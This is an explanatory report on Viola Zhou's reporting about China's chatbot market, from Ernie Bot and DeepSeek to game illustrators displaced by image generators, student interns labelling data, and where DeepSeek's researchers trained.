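# Viola Zhou's reporting on China's chatbot race and generative AI industry

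## Viola Zhou and the Chinese chatbot market she covers

Viola Zhou is a senior reporter who covers China's technology industry for Rest of World, a nonprofit news site about technology outside the West. Since 2023, her subjects have included generative AI, or AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. For the Chinese public, the country's generative AI industry began with Ernie Bot, a chatbot that the search company Baidu unveiled in March 2023. By 2026, the industry had startups listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and large American companies as customers.

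Zhou previously worked at VICE, where she wrote about people going without food and medical care under China's Covid lockdowns and about Tesla opening a showroom in Xinjiang. At Rest of World, she covers factories and online shopping as well as AI. In early 2025, she shared on Bluesky a story written with Selina Cheng, which revealed that Foxconn had stopped sending Chinese workers to its iPhone plants in India, and another that exposed merchants who shipped goods to Americans with fake postage labels. The AI stories she shared there between November 2024 and May 2026 are mostly about people: the researchers behind the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, her mother, who consults DeepSeek's chatbot about her health, and Chinese "math kids" who became AI researchers in Silicon Valley. Other newsrooms, including Bloomberg, Caixin, AFP and Fortune, covered launches, prices and user counts daily, and the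 history of the chatbot market draws largely on their reporting.

Sophie Schmidt, daughter of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched Rest of World in 2020. In an email to donors, reproduced in Talking Biz News' *Rest of World to cease publication as standalone in 2027* (2026), she wrote that the site had reported on more than 100 countries and worked with over 400 local freelancers. It would stop publishing on its own at the end of January 2027, but its stories would stay online, and she was looking for an institution to take over the name and catalogue. *Rest of World faces prospect of shutting down* (Tani, 2026) attributes the site's trouble to the loss of readers from social media and web search. According to a longer passage of that article, reproduced in *What's caused Rest of World's downfall* (Roush, 2026), after traffic fell, around the start of Donald Trump's second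 term, the editors gave priority to Western readers and to regions that would interest Americans, including China. This shift is no reason to doubt Zhou's findings, but it may help explain why so much of her recent AI work has an American side to it.

### Reporting on China from outside it

In March 2025 Zhou described her working conditions to the Columbia Journalism Review. Foreign outlets find it very hard to get journalism visas for China, and Chinese citizens are not usually allowed to work there as foreign correspondents. As a result, few reporters are on the ground. Most, including Zhou, work remotely, which she described as "stalking people on the internet or doing phone calls."

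Many of the executives Zhou wants to interview decline to talk. She said an American chief executive with a success to announce goes on television the next day, while a Chinese one has to lie low because attention is bad for Chinese technology entrepreneurs. Executives also expect an English-language outlet to turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China. They have no control over how a foreign reporter frames their words, whereas they know domestic media will not make them sound critical of the authorities.

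These limits affect the evidence in her stories. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Zhou learned a good deal from employees who were writing about it on X. Anyone can check those posts, which have names and dates on them. But people celebrating in public under their own names are unlikely to air doubts about their employer, and staff who never post are left out. A phone call gives her one person's account of a workplace but doesn't let her observe it. And since executives rarely explain themselves, figures for users or costs tend to reach the public as company announcements that outsiders can't audit.

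The restrictions are looser when her subjects live outside China. For her May 2026 feature on Chinese researchers in California, Zhou spent six months getting to know their circle and briefly lived in a house with some of them, according to Longreads (2026), which recommended the piece. Her evidence is therefore likely to be fullest on Chinese people abroad and her own family, and thinnest on what happens in Chinese companies' boardrooms.

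### Ernie Bot's two launches

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve. To answer a question, it predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Further training on sample answers, some of them written or rated by people, enables the model to hold a conversation. None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true, so models also produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

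OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such chatbot to reach a mass public, in November 2022. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, was the first big Chinese company to show a rival, but its presentation in March 2023 went badly. Baidu played a recorded demonstration in which Ernie Bot summarised the plot of a science-fiction novel and solved a simple algebra problem. According to the Taipei Times (2023), this format avoided the risk of politically or factually incorrect answers. Baidu showed none of the uses it had earlier promised, which ranged from cloud computing to autonomous driving. Its shares fell during the presentation by as much as 10 percent according to the Taipei Times, and by nearly 6.4 percent according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The two may have used prices from different moments. The shares recovered the next day, after analysts at Citigroup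 and other brokerages reviewed the product favourably.

Hardly anyone could test Ernie for themselves. ChinaTalk reported that only 650 of Baidu's business partners had access codes, so the first share-price reaction was based on a video. Others looked for another way to use the chatbot, including Wu Xiaobo, a management professor at Zhejiang University, who found an account on the messaging app WeChat that passed questions on to Ernie. He asked why Yiwu, a Chinese wholesale-trading city, can predict the next American president, and got back a sensible paragraph about the city's many foreign buyers.

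Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August 2023. DW's *China* (2023) called it the first Chinese AI chatbot fully available to the public, with bots from two young companies, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, following the same day. Terra Daily (2023) reported that SenseTime, an older AI company, also opened registration for its own service. The shared date is unlikely to be a coincidence. Beijing had issued new rules for generative AI that month, and Irene Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, cited MIT Technology Review's view that Baidu had probably received regulatory approval after five months of invitation-only use.

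### Censorship as a product constraint

Baidu had reason to be cautious. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) reported that regulators had banned Xiaobing, a 2014 chatbot, for an "unpatriotic attitude", and that a newer one, ChatYuan, had gone offline within days of its launch. Regulators had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public.

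The difficulty is partly technical. A search engine can remove a page from its results, but a language model composes each answer afresh and may reply differently when a question is reworded, so no developer can fully control the output in advance. A company can choose the training text, train the model further on approved answers to delicate questions, and add filters that block certain questions or replies. When AFP's reporters tried Ernie in its first days of public use, the app gave answers in line with the state's position on some taboo subjects and would not process questions on others (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The answers that matched the state's position look like the result of training and the blocked questions like the result of a filter, though Baidu's design is not visible from outside.

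The China Project's article argued that all this would make Chinese firms' chatbots worse as well as less open. ChatGPT gained over 100 million users within three months, and their conversations gave OpenAI material for improving it. A firm that is afraid to open its chatbot to the public doesn't get that material, and a heavily restricted model is likely to be less useful. The argument fits the facts of 2023 reasonably well, since Ernie was open only to invited users for five months while ChatGPT was gaining millions of users.

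It did worse as a forecast. DeepSeek's app topped the download charts in January 2025 with Chinese censorship built in, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*. ChinaFile stated its conclusion in the title of a 2026 piece, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. A plausible reason is that most paying work for a language model, such as writing code or summarising contracts, seldom involves Taiwan or Tiananmen.

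However, adoption is a poor test of whether a chatbot informs people. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) examined DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, a model from the e-commerce company Alibaba. In RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the head of its investigation desk judged that Chinese models offer no prospect, for now, of access to reliable information. RSF campaigns for press freedom, and one would expect these systems to perform worst on news. ChinaFile's claim and RSF's can both be right, because a model may be good at programming and sell well abroad but still mislead Chinese readers about their own government.

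### The startups, Doubao and the trouble with user counts

Baidu's lead drew two groups of rivals. The first was a set of startups that investors came to call the six tigers: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and MiniMax dates from 2021, although Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* placed the founding of all six in the surge that followed ChatGPT. The money did arrive after ChatGPT, and each startup was soon worth more than $1 billion. According to Caixin Global (2025), American limits on the computing power they could buy held them back and pushed them towards more efficient algorithms, and they also had to compete with domestic giants that had far more money.

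ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the most important of the tech giants. It released the chatbot Doubao in August 2023. By May 2024, Doubao had overtaken Ernie Bot in popularity, Jane Zhang reported for Bloomberg in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (2024).

Baidu's own figures from the same period show no sign that it was losing ground. In October 2023, chief executive Robin Li presented Ernie 4.0, this time with questions answered live, and said it matched OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2023) reported that Ernie then had 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT. In April 2024, a month before the Bloomberg story, Li claimed 200 million users, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025), citing Baidu's data, put the number at 430 million in November 2024, more than nine times the figure from thirteen months earlier.

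The claims and the ranking most likely differ because they measure different things. A total user count usually includes everyone who has ever signed up, even someone who tried Ernie once in September 2023 and never came back, so it can only rise. Active users are those who opened the app within a given day or month, and that number falls when people leave. For example, a hypothetical chatbot with 200 million sign-ups, 5 percent of whom return in a given month, has 10 million active users. Another with 40 million sign-ups, 40 percent of whom return, has 16 million active users despite having a fifth as many sign-ups.

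Total user counts tend to favor an older service that gets traffic from a famous search engine. Active use is a better measure of who is winning, because a firm can make money from subscriptions or advertising only if people keep using its service. Later claims, such as the more than 600 million users that RSF cites for DeepSeek, call for the same caution.

### How the companies try to earn money

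Every chatbot answer costs money because the model has to run on expensive chips to produce it, a stage engineers call inference. The obvious way to cover that cost is a monthly subscription, but this has proved hard in China. Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI apps eye overseas markets for growth amid tough competition* that firms had rushed out hundreds of models and related apps, then struggled to persuade companies or consumers to pay for them.

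In February 2025, Baidu announced that it would stop charging ordinary users. According to Fortune, it credited lower inference costs and promised a new search function, free from April. The timing suggests that competition from DeepSeek was another reason. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and its free app had reached the top of the charts less than three weeks before the announcement. R1 matched recent American models at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. Zhou told CJR that R1 did challenge the idea that better models need ever more chips, but that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips early and built on Silicon Valley research that used a great many of them. These qualifications mattered less than the price to a company trying to sell a chatbot in Beijing.

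Larger firms can use their chatbots to attract customers for paid services. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all rent out computing, and a business that wants a language model in its own software can pay a cloud provider by the token. The startups have no cloud business to support them. MiniMax turned to entertainment. Caixin found that it was earning $70 million a year from advertising and subscriptions across three products, including Talkie, which had been the fifth most downloaded free entertainment app in the United States.

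Talkie is also an example of selling abroad, which many Chinese app makers now do first. Caixin Global (2024) reported that competition and regulation push them out of the home market, while overseas customers are used to paying for subscriptions. Selling abroad is legally complex, because rules on moving data across borders lead firms to set up in several jurisdictions at once. Zhou sees the same pattern well beyond AI. She told CJR that Chinese technology companies go abroad because competition at home has become so fierce and because, after some two decades of development, their products can compete. They then run into political resistance in the United States, she said.

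In *The Mongolian startup defying Big Tech with its own LLM*, from August 2025, Zhou wrote about Egune AI, which trains models for Mongolian language and culture on 128 graphics chips, a tiny number by the industry's standards. She presented its work as one of several efforts by smaller nations to depend less on American and Chinese technology giants.

Giving the model away looks like the strangest strategy. Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The press often calls these models "open-source", although developers commonly keep the training data to themselves. DeepSeek made the practice famous, and its competitors adopted it. By September 2025 Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun were releasing open-weight models, The Wire China (2025) reported, and engineers at Moonshot said that their K2 model relied heavily on DeepSeek's. Even Baidu, which had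 kept its models closed, began to publish the weights of some of its flagship models, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Releasing a model for free attracts attention and outside programmers, who build on it and may later pay its maker to host it. This fits Zhou's account, in which reputation and brand are important motives for Chinese firms. But any cloud company can host the same weights and charge less, and a rival can quickly build on the firm's research, as K2 shows.

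### The market in 2026

Investors were willing to wait for profits. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. TPI Media Group called the debuts dazzling, but named American export controls and the question of how to become profitable among the obstacles ahead. The chip designer Biren also listed there, and by April share offerings in the city were at a five-year high, Fortune (2026) reported.

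According to the same article, China's National Data Administration put the country's use of language models at 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, a 1,400-fold increase in a little over two years. That is 100,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people, about the length of a short novel. Nobody reads that much, so most of the tokens must come from software working on people's behalf, such as programs that write code, sort documents or reason through many steps before showing a result. Token volume is therefore a fair measure of how much computing the models do, but it gives little indication of how many people use them or what they pay.

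By then, Chinese models had also passed American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. This is better evidence of preference than a sign-up total, because developers could easily have sent each request to a competing model. But OpenRouter's figures leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and developers who shop around are probably more sensitive to price than most.

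In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the best American systems than many had thought possible so soon. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model of that standard for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and, briefly, its place as the world's most valuable company. Fortune also found American startups and Fortune 500 companies "quietly" building Chinese models into their operations because they were cheap and good enough. This use is hard to count, and an American firm that runs open weights on its own servers may pay the Chinese developer nothing.

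## Artists and student workers in the AI boom

In 2023, while Baidu and its rivals were releasing their first chatbots, Zhou published two investigations about people far removed from the industry's highly paid researchers. The first, in April, was about video game illustrators who feared losing their work to AI as their clients began using image generators. The second, in September, was about vocational-school students who had to label data for AI companies to graduate.

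### The illustrators

An image generator makes a picture from a written description. The most common kind is trained on a vast number of captioned images and learns to remove random noise from them. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, and within months Chinese game companies were using such programs to make characters, backdrops and posters.

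Zhou interviewed seven game illustrators for *AI is already taking video game illustrators' jobs in China* (April 2023). Amber Yu, a freelancer, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional poster, and had once spent a week on one. Those commissions had stopped since February. Game companies now offered her a tenth of her old rate to correct lighting and skewed body parts in AI-generated images.

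An independent art studio in Chongqing had laid off five of its 15 character illustrators that year. Xu Yingying, who worked there, thought AI was partly to blame and said two people could potentially do the work of ten. An artist at a leading game company in Guangdong said that employees used to draw one scene or character a day and could now produce 40 for their bosses to choose from. Her colleagues were staying late to produce even more because they feared layoffs. A boss choosing among 40 images discards most of them, so the increase doesn't mean that one artist can replace 40.

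Zhou also reported evidence on the other side. NetEase, one of China's largest game companies, told her that it wanted to help its artists work "faster or more efficiently" and trained its models on material it owned or licensed. This is weak evidence about jobs, since a company with faster artists can make more art or employ fewer people. Zigi Mo, who ran a studio in Chengdu, said Midjourney and Stable Diffusion could not replace any of his workers. His staff used the programs to polish illustrations, but the programs could not come up with designs for a client's specific needs.

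Players resisted too. Some told Zhou that they would accept AI-made avatars and outfits but wouldn't pay as much for them. After players caught an illustrator using AI for an *Alchemy Stars* poster, the mobile game's developer, a Tencent studio, promised not to use AI-made artwork.

This resistance seems to have protected some kinds of work. Guo and Wen interviewed nine people in the business between 2023 and 2025 for *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry* (2025). They found companies seldom used AI images directly for characters, which players pay for, but used them boldly for backgrounds, which attract less attention. Subcontractors had less protection. One artist said his outsourcing company had laid off more than half its staff as clients turned to AI, and two other interviewees said studios were using AI to make simple artwork they had once outsourced. An independent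 developer had told Zhou much the same in 2023. The losses probably fell first on freelancers like Yu and outside studios like Xu's.

### The 70 percent figure

Leo Li, a recruiter in Hangzhou, told Zhou that illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70 percent over the previous year, which became the most widely repeated number in her article. He blamed regulatory pressure and a slowing economy as well as AI. Zhou added that a months-long freeze on new game licences in 2021 had put thousands of developers out of business.

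Other outlets dropped or played down these qualifications. Kotaku's *Fans Are Already Revolting Against AI* kept regulation as a cause but left out the weak economy and the fact that the number came from one recruiter. Game World Observer, a trade site, attributed the fall to AI adoption. Gamedaim opened by claiming that AI had put 70 percent of China's game illustrators out of work, but gave Li's other causes further down. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2023), an academic paper, cites the Game World Observer article, whose headline attributes the fall to "rapid AI adoption". Zhou's own headline mentions only AI, which may have contributed to these omissions.

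Even with all three causes restored, the figure needs careful interpretation. A recruiter knows more about vacancies than about who is already employed, so Li may well have been describing job openings. If companies advertise 30 posts where they once advertised 100, openings have fallen by 70 percent even if nobody has been laid off.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Li's year began around April 2022, but according to Zhou, Chinese game companies had been using the new image generators for only a few months. The industry was already shrinking. According to an industry report cited by Guo and Wen, revenue fell 10.33 percent in 2022, the sharpest drop in eight years.

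There is better evidence that AI did some damage. A few days before Zhou's article appeared, *Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over* (Liu and Liu, 2023) reported that a game outsourcing company had let go about 30 percent of its staff, including many key animators, in three months. The company's director of special effects said the situation was "basically stable" by then.

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source on what happened later. It draws on interviews with a group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, so it records what they thought at the time. In 2022, a game artist at a large company was confident that AI could not do what his studio did. By 2025 he had left, and he said people still in the industry were getting offers of half the 7,000 yuan he used to make. An illustrator who once produced one concept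 drawing a week could now produce three or four a day for about the same money, and her clients asked for more revisions because she was fast.

Of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025, five reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the industry, and it includes hobbyists. But it suggests that job counts would miss some of the harm, since the illustrator kept working while the price of each picture fell.

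### Students who label data to graduate

Data annotation means labelling images, text or sound by hand so that AI systems can be trained on them. For a self-driving car, for example, an annotator draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian in a video and labels it. During training, the model's predictions are checked against these boxes. A model needs a vast number of them, so companies look for cheap labour.

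In *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (2023), Zhou and Caiwei Chen, then a Rest of World reporter in New York, described how companies find workers to label data. An AI company or carmaker gives the work to a labelling firm, which recruits interns through a vocational school. The students can't easily refuse, because they need an internship to graduate.

Managers at labelling firms in three regions said student interns cost less than other workers and that firms did not have to pay their social security. Two of the managers said schools often took a commission, and a recruiter in Jiangsu province said it could be as much as half of a student's pay. Local governments in poorer inland regions often backed the annotation centres because they were eager for investment and jobs.

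One student, whom the article calls Lucy, enrolled in computer science in Shandong province expecting to become a programmer. In 2021 she spent four months sorting audio files, tagging children in surveillance footage and telling trees from pedestrians in driving videos. Her school required the whole class to do this work. She earned just over 1,000 yuan ($137) a month, about 80 percent of the local minimum wage.

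Xia Bingqing, a researcher at East China Normal University, had interviewed other students who worked as interns and earned 0.2 yuan per bounding box, or 1,000 yuan for 5,000 boxes. In 2020, a team made up mostly of female vocational students screened violent and pornographic material to train a content-moderation system for NetEase, according to a former manager.

Sometimes the school and the labelling firm had the same owner. The founder of Mengdong, a firm in Guizhou province that had worked for Baidu, Alibaba and JD.com, also ran a college. Zhou and Chen cite a state media report that 1,461 students worked for Mengdong in 2021 and brought in more than 19 million yuan, about 13,000 yuan each. The firm said that it paid the students and that those from rural areas could work off their school fees.

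This system existed before AI companies adopted it. In the summer of 2010, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn used 150,000 student interns in its Chinese factories, according to *Interns or Workers?* (2015). Most of the annotation in Zhou and Chen's article was for driving, surveillance, content moderation and homework tools rather than chatbots, and several of the cases date from before ChatGPT. The investigation is therefore better evidence about Chinese AI in general than about the generative AI boom of 2023.

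### The 2022 rules and the Jiuquan centre

By the time the article appeared, the government had tried to stop the worst abuses. China's Ministry of Education (2021) and seven other state bodies signed new internship rules on 31 December 2021 and published them in January 2022. Zou (2022) reported in *Boundaries set for vocational students' internships* that some schools had sent students to work long hours on assembly lines. In July 2021, a 17-year-old had killed himself after his school made him work at a factory in Shenzhen.

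The regulations, titled *职业学校学生实习管理规定* in Chinese, forbid schools and employers from taking a cut of interns' pay. They also ban internships consisting only of simple, repetitive work and bar agencies from organising placements. Interns may not work overtime, night shifts or rest days unless the occupation requires it and the authorities know in advance. Interns should generally make up no more than 10 percent of an employer's staff and no more than 20 percent of the people in any one type of job.

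The pay rule is looser than the duty to pay the minimum wage that Zhou and Chen's article describes. An intern who can work fairly independently should "in principle" receive at least 80 percent of the employer's wage for the post, or its lowest wage grade. China Daily, which published Zou's report, described the second option as the minimum wage.

Unlike Lucy's internship, a case involving Baidu came after these rules. In March 2022, a year before it unveiled Ernie Bot, Baidu set up an annotation centre with a vocational school in Jiuquan, in the poor north-western province of Gansu, and received 30 million yuan ($4.1 million) from the city government. Later that year, a student intern wrote on the mayor's online message board that the school was forcing more than 160 students to annotate data for Baidu or lose their degrees.

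Baidu told Rest of World that it had not been aware of this, that it put labour rights and "the dignity of employees" first, and that it urged its service providers to do the same. Baidu had founded the Jiuquan centre together with the school, without the long chain of contractors that may well keep a company from knowing how a school recruits its interns. The student's post is one person's allegation, but it was specific and public, and the city could have investigated it.

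### Pay, and the limits of anonymous testimony

An anonymous manager at another labelling firm said his student annotators earned 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, of which their schools took 600 to 1,000 yuan. If the schools took the smaller cut from the lower wage and the larger cut from the higher one, they took 20 to 25 percent and left the students 2,400 to 3,000 yuan. The students worked eight hours a day, six days a week, or about 208 hours a month, so they earned 11.5 to 14.4 yuan (roughly $1.60 to $2) an hour after the schools' cut. Over six months, a school that sent 100 students on these terms would collect 360,000 to 600,000 yuan.

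The manager also said that 60 percent of his annotators were vocational students, three times the usual limit for a single kind of post under the 2022 rules. Another business owner, also anonymous, estimated that students made up 20 to 30 percent of annotators nationwide. That figure is a guess, but it is compatible with the manager's because some firms hired few students or none through schools. Zhou and Chen put the total workforce at hundreds of thousands. Even if it was only 200,000, the owner's estimate would mean 40,000 to 60,000 students.

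The investigation is strongest in its account of how schools and firms share the students' labour, and weakest in its two percentages. Testimony like this can establish that a practice exists and how it works. Managers, students, school staff and a recruiter in different provinces described much the same arrangement, and the managers had little to gain by admitting that they used students to save money. But readers can't check the manager's sums against a payslip, and an unnamed firm can't dispute them. The interviews also can't show how common the practice is, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

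### Annotation and jobs since 2023

Zhou and Chen wrote that global technology companies sent annotation work to Africa and Southeast Asia, while Chinese companies used workers in China's poorer provinces. That difference has since narrowed. In 2025, other Rest of World reporters wrote about workers in Kenya annotating data for Chinese firms.

The Chinese government now promotes annotation as an answer to job losses. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presented data labelling as an exciting new opportunity, while state policy encouraged people to retrain as annotators and "AI trainers". On social media, some people described low pay, repetitive tasks, few prospects and training certificates that employers did not value. Lucy had made similar complaints three years earlier. She stayed at her annotation company for another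 year, then left because the pay was too low and took a marketing job.

Some of the newer work calls for professional skills. In *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026), Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, says that helping to train a translation model brought him more work, at least for a time, and that translators' pay has fallen by more than half compared with years ago.

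An independent developer told Zhou in 2023 that programmers or customer service staff might be next after the illustrators. By 2026 programmers were losing jobs. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. In Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), a contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou said her employer had begun quietly firing contractors after ordering staff to use AI tools. It had also started hiring fewer graduates.

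National statistics do not show how much of this is due to AI. Urban unemployment was about 5 percent in August 2026, and roughly three times that among non-students aged 16 to 24. If AI led companies to hire fewer graduates, young people would be hurt first, but China's slowing economy, which Li blamed in 2023, would have the same effect.

Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. One of Guo and Wen's interviewees said that game companies would never cite AI as the reason for a layoff, because they kept their use of it secret. According to Reuters, Beijing wants companies to adopt AI quickly, but not so visibly that layoffs threaten social stability. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reported that courts and arbitration panels had ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI, so a company that admits to replacing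 someone with AI may now risk a legal claim.

In October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the guidelines prioritise AI in dangerous work and in sectors short of labour, and call for careful control of its pace in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson considered it new for such a senior body to call for caution so plainly, although the government still wants AI to spread. Many of the economists he surveyed doubted that there would be enough money for retraining, or that the new jobs would arrive in time.

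## DeepSeek and the careers of Chinese AI researchers

Language model researchers had far better prospects in 2025 than the illustrators and annotators, and companies in China and the United States competed to hire them. In *DeepSeek's rise shows why China's top AI talent is skipping Silicon Valley* (February 2025), Zhou explained why more of them were choosing China. The article came out within weeks of the release of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Fifteen months later, she published a feature about Chinese researchers who had chosen California.

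### The graduates who stayed

In 2023, Zizheng Pan finished an internship at Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. He could have stayed in Silicon Valley but joined DeepSeek, then an obscure startup in eastern China. His mentor at Nvidia, Zhiding Yu, later wrote that many of the company's best people came from China and didn't have to work at an American firm to succeed (Sun, 2025). *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents' New Career Choice*, Sun's account, retells much of Zhou's article.

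Zhou's article named visa hurdles and high living costs as reasons to stay in China. Sun added being close to family and getting an important job early in one's career. An AI researcher at a leading American technology company said that many Chinese students were no longer very interested in full-time jobs in America. Some interns turned down their offers.

DeepSeek recruited recent graduates and interns from China's top universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* had described the same hiring practice in January. College Towns looked up the education of R1's core contributors and found degrees from Peking, Tsinghua, Nanjing and Beihang universities, but it could find nothing about several contributors. One core contributor, Junxiao Song, earned his doctorate in Hong Kong, where he was nicknamed "dashi",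 or great master.

DeepSeek also had to outbid other Chinese employers. Sun cites a report by the Chinese technology publication 36Kr that DeepSeek paid more than ByteDance, encouraged staff to choose their own projects and gave them ample computing power. Computing power is a strong draw because researchers need many chips to test ideas about large models.

Pan's story and the anonymous researcher's remark help explain why some people turned America down, but they don't show how many did. Sun cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degree in China, but the finding doesn't cover where they went next. Sun also emphasizes people who had studied in the United States and gone home, whereas Zhou's headline is about people who skip Silicon Valley. Even Pan had studied abroad, at Monash University in Australia, according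 to College Towns.

### Rivalry and motives

In her March 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Zhou argued that American coverage misread what these researchers wanted. She said DeepSeek's staff were using X to discuss technical problems with researchers at American companies, and treated R1 as a scientific breakthrough they were proud of and eager to share. She contrasted this with the stereotype that every Chinese business, and even every individual, acts to compete with America. People she spoke to in the industry wanted to build a name for themselves and a brand for their companies.

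Zhou allowed that there might be "some sense of nationalism", but she thought reporters shouldn't start from politics. In her view, Chinese researchers follow American work closely for ideas that help them survive in a saturated market at home. Many entrepreneurs would like to get out of the technology war altogether.

Yu Zhou, a professor at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, had similarly said in the February article that Google and Microsoft inspired China's internet founders in the early 2000s, and that OpenAI inspired the young engineers of the 2020s. In Yu Zhou's view, Americans mistake this admiration for an attempt to "unseat America".

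The reaction inside China was more patriotic. ChinaTalk quoted China Daily, which called it "a historical moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT in the United States. It also quoted Feng Ji, founder of the games studio Game Science, who said DeepSeek's achievement "shapes our national destiny". Both are outside DeepSeek, so their reactions are weak evidence about why its researchers do their work. But personal and national pride can be hard to separate. According to Fortune (2025), peers of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, say he once spoke of wanting to earn the respect of the US-dominated technology world.

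A stronger objection accepts everything Zhou says about motives. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written for the Hoover Institution with Stanford HAI, Zegart and Johnston (2025) argue that researchers who train in America and return home take their skills with them, and that China produces many more who never needed American training. Limits on chip exports affect neither group. So a graduate who only wants an interesting job near home still adds to China's capabilities. Stanford HAI concluded in its policy brief that the United States must compete to attract and keep the best researchers.

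Zhou's interview doesn't contradict this. She called DeepSeek a reminder of how strong China's talent pool is, and said people could debate whether it was a political threat. She would probably disagree with Zegart and Johnston's description of the traffic as a "one-way knowledge transfer". DeepSeek publishes its papers and model weights, so American researchers can learn from them too. Zhou returned to the subject in *What AI race? China and U.S. AI worlds are tightly connected* (May 2026). Pulse Augur's summary of that article, *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, says American labs inspired their Chinese counterparts, and DeepSeek and Qwen then influenced researchers in the United States.

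Zegart and Johnston also call the path from China to America and back "state-aligned", though they concede that no one can infer a researcher's intentions from a list of past employers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) takes a position between theirs and Zhou's, arguing that state planning drives Chinese AI but that the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals. A government can plan an industry even if the people working in it care mostly about their research and pay.

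### What DeepSeek proved about chips

Other accounts of DeepSeek's hardware and costs support Zhou's view that R1 weakened the case for ever more chips but did not refute it.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, began buying Nvidia-powered computing systems in 2019, well before most Chinese firms. According to Fortune, it became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips, which became critical when the United States restricted sales. Liang compared the purchase to buying a piano, saying he could afford one and had people eager to play it.

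DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is built. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs and the purchase of the chips. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that it was unfair to compare $5 million for DeepSeek with the hundreds of millions that American firms need.

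DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a weakened version of Nvidia's H100 chip. Allen explained that Nvidia had designed it for the Chinese market to comply with the American export controls of October 2022, which limited a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Slow connections seriously hamper training because thousands of chips must constantly share their results, so DeepSeek's engineers had good reason to look for methods that needed less communication.

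This fits Zhou's view that the restrictions were pushing Chinese companies to become more creative and less reliant on American hardware. She also doubted that governments could stop the flow of knowledge as long as clever people on both sides could read each other's research. But DeepSeek's success doesn't clearly show what a laboratory can do without good chips, because it bought many before the controls began, which a Chinese startup founded in 2025 could not have done.

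### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Zegart and Johnston provide some of the numbers that Zhou's article lacked. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025. The catalogue listed the institutions where 201 of them had studied or worked. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added two later papers and used a stricter rule for whom to include.

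| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The result broadly supports Zhou's reporting. More than half of the authors had no record of studying or working outside China, and the proportion barely changed as the team grew. Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States.

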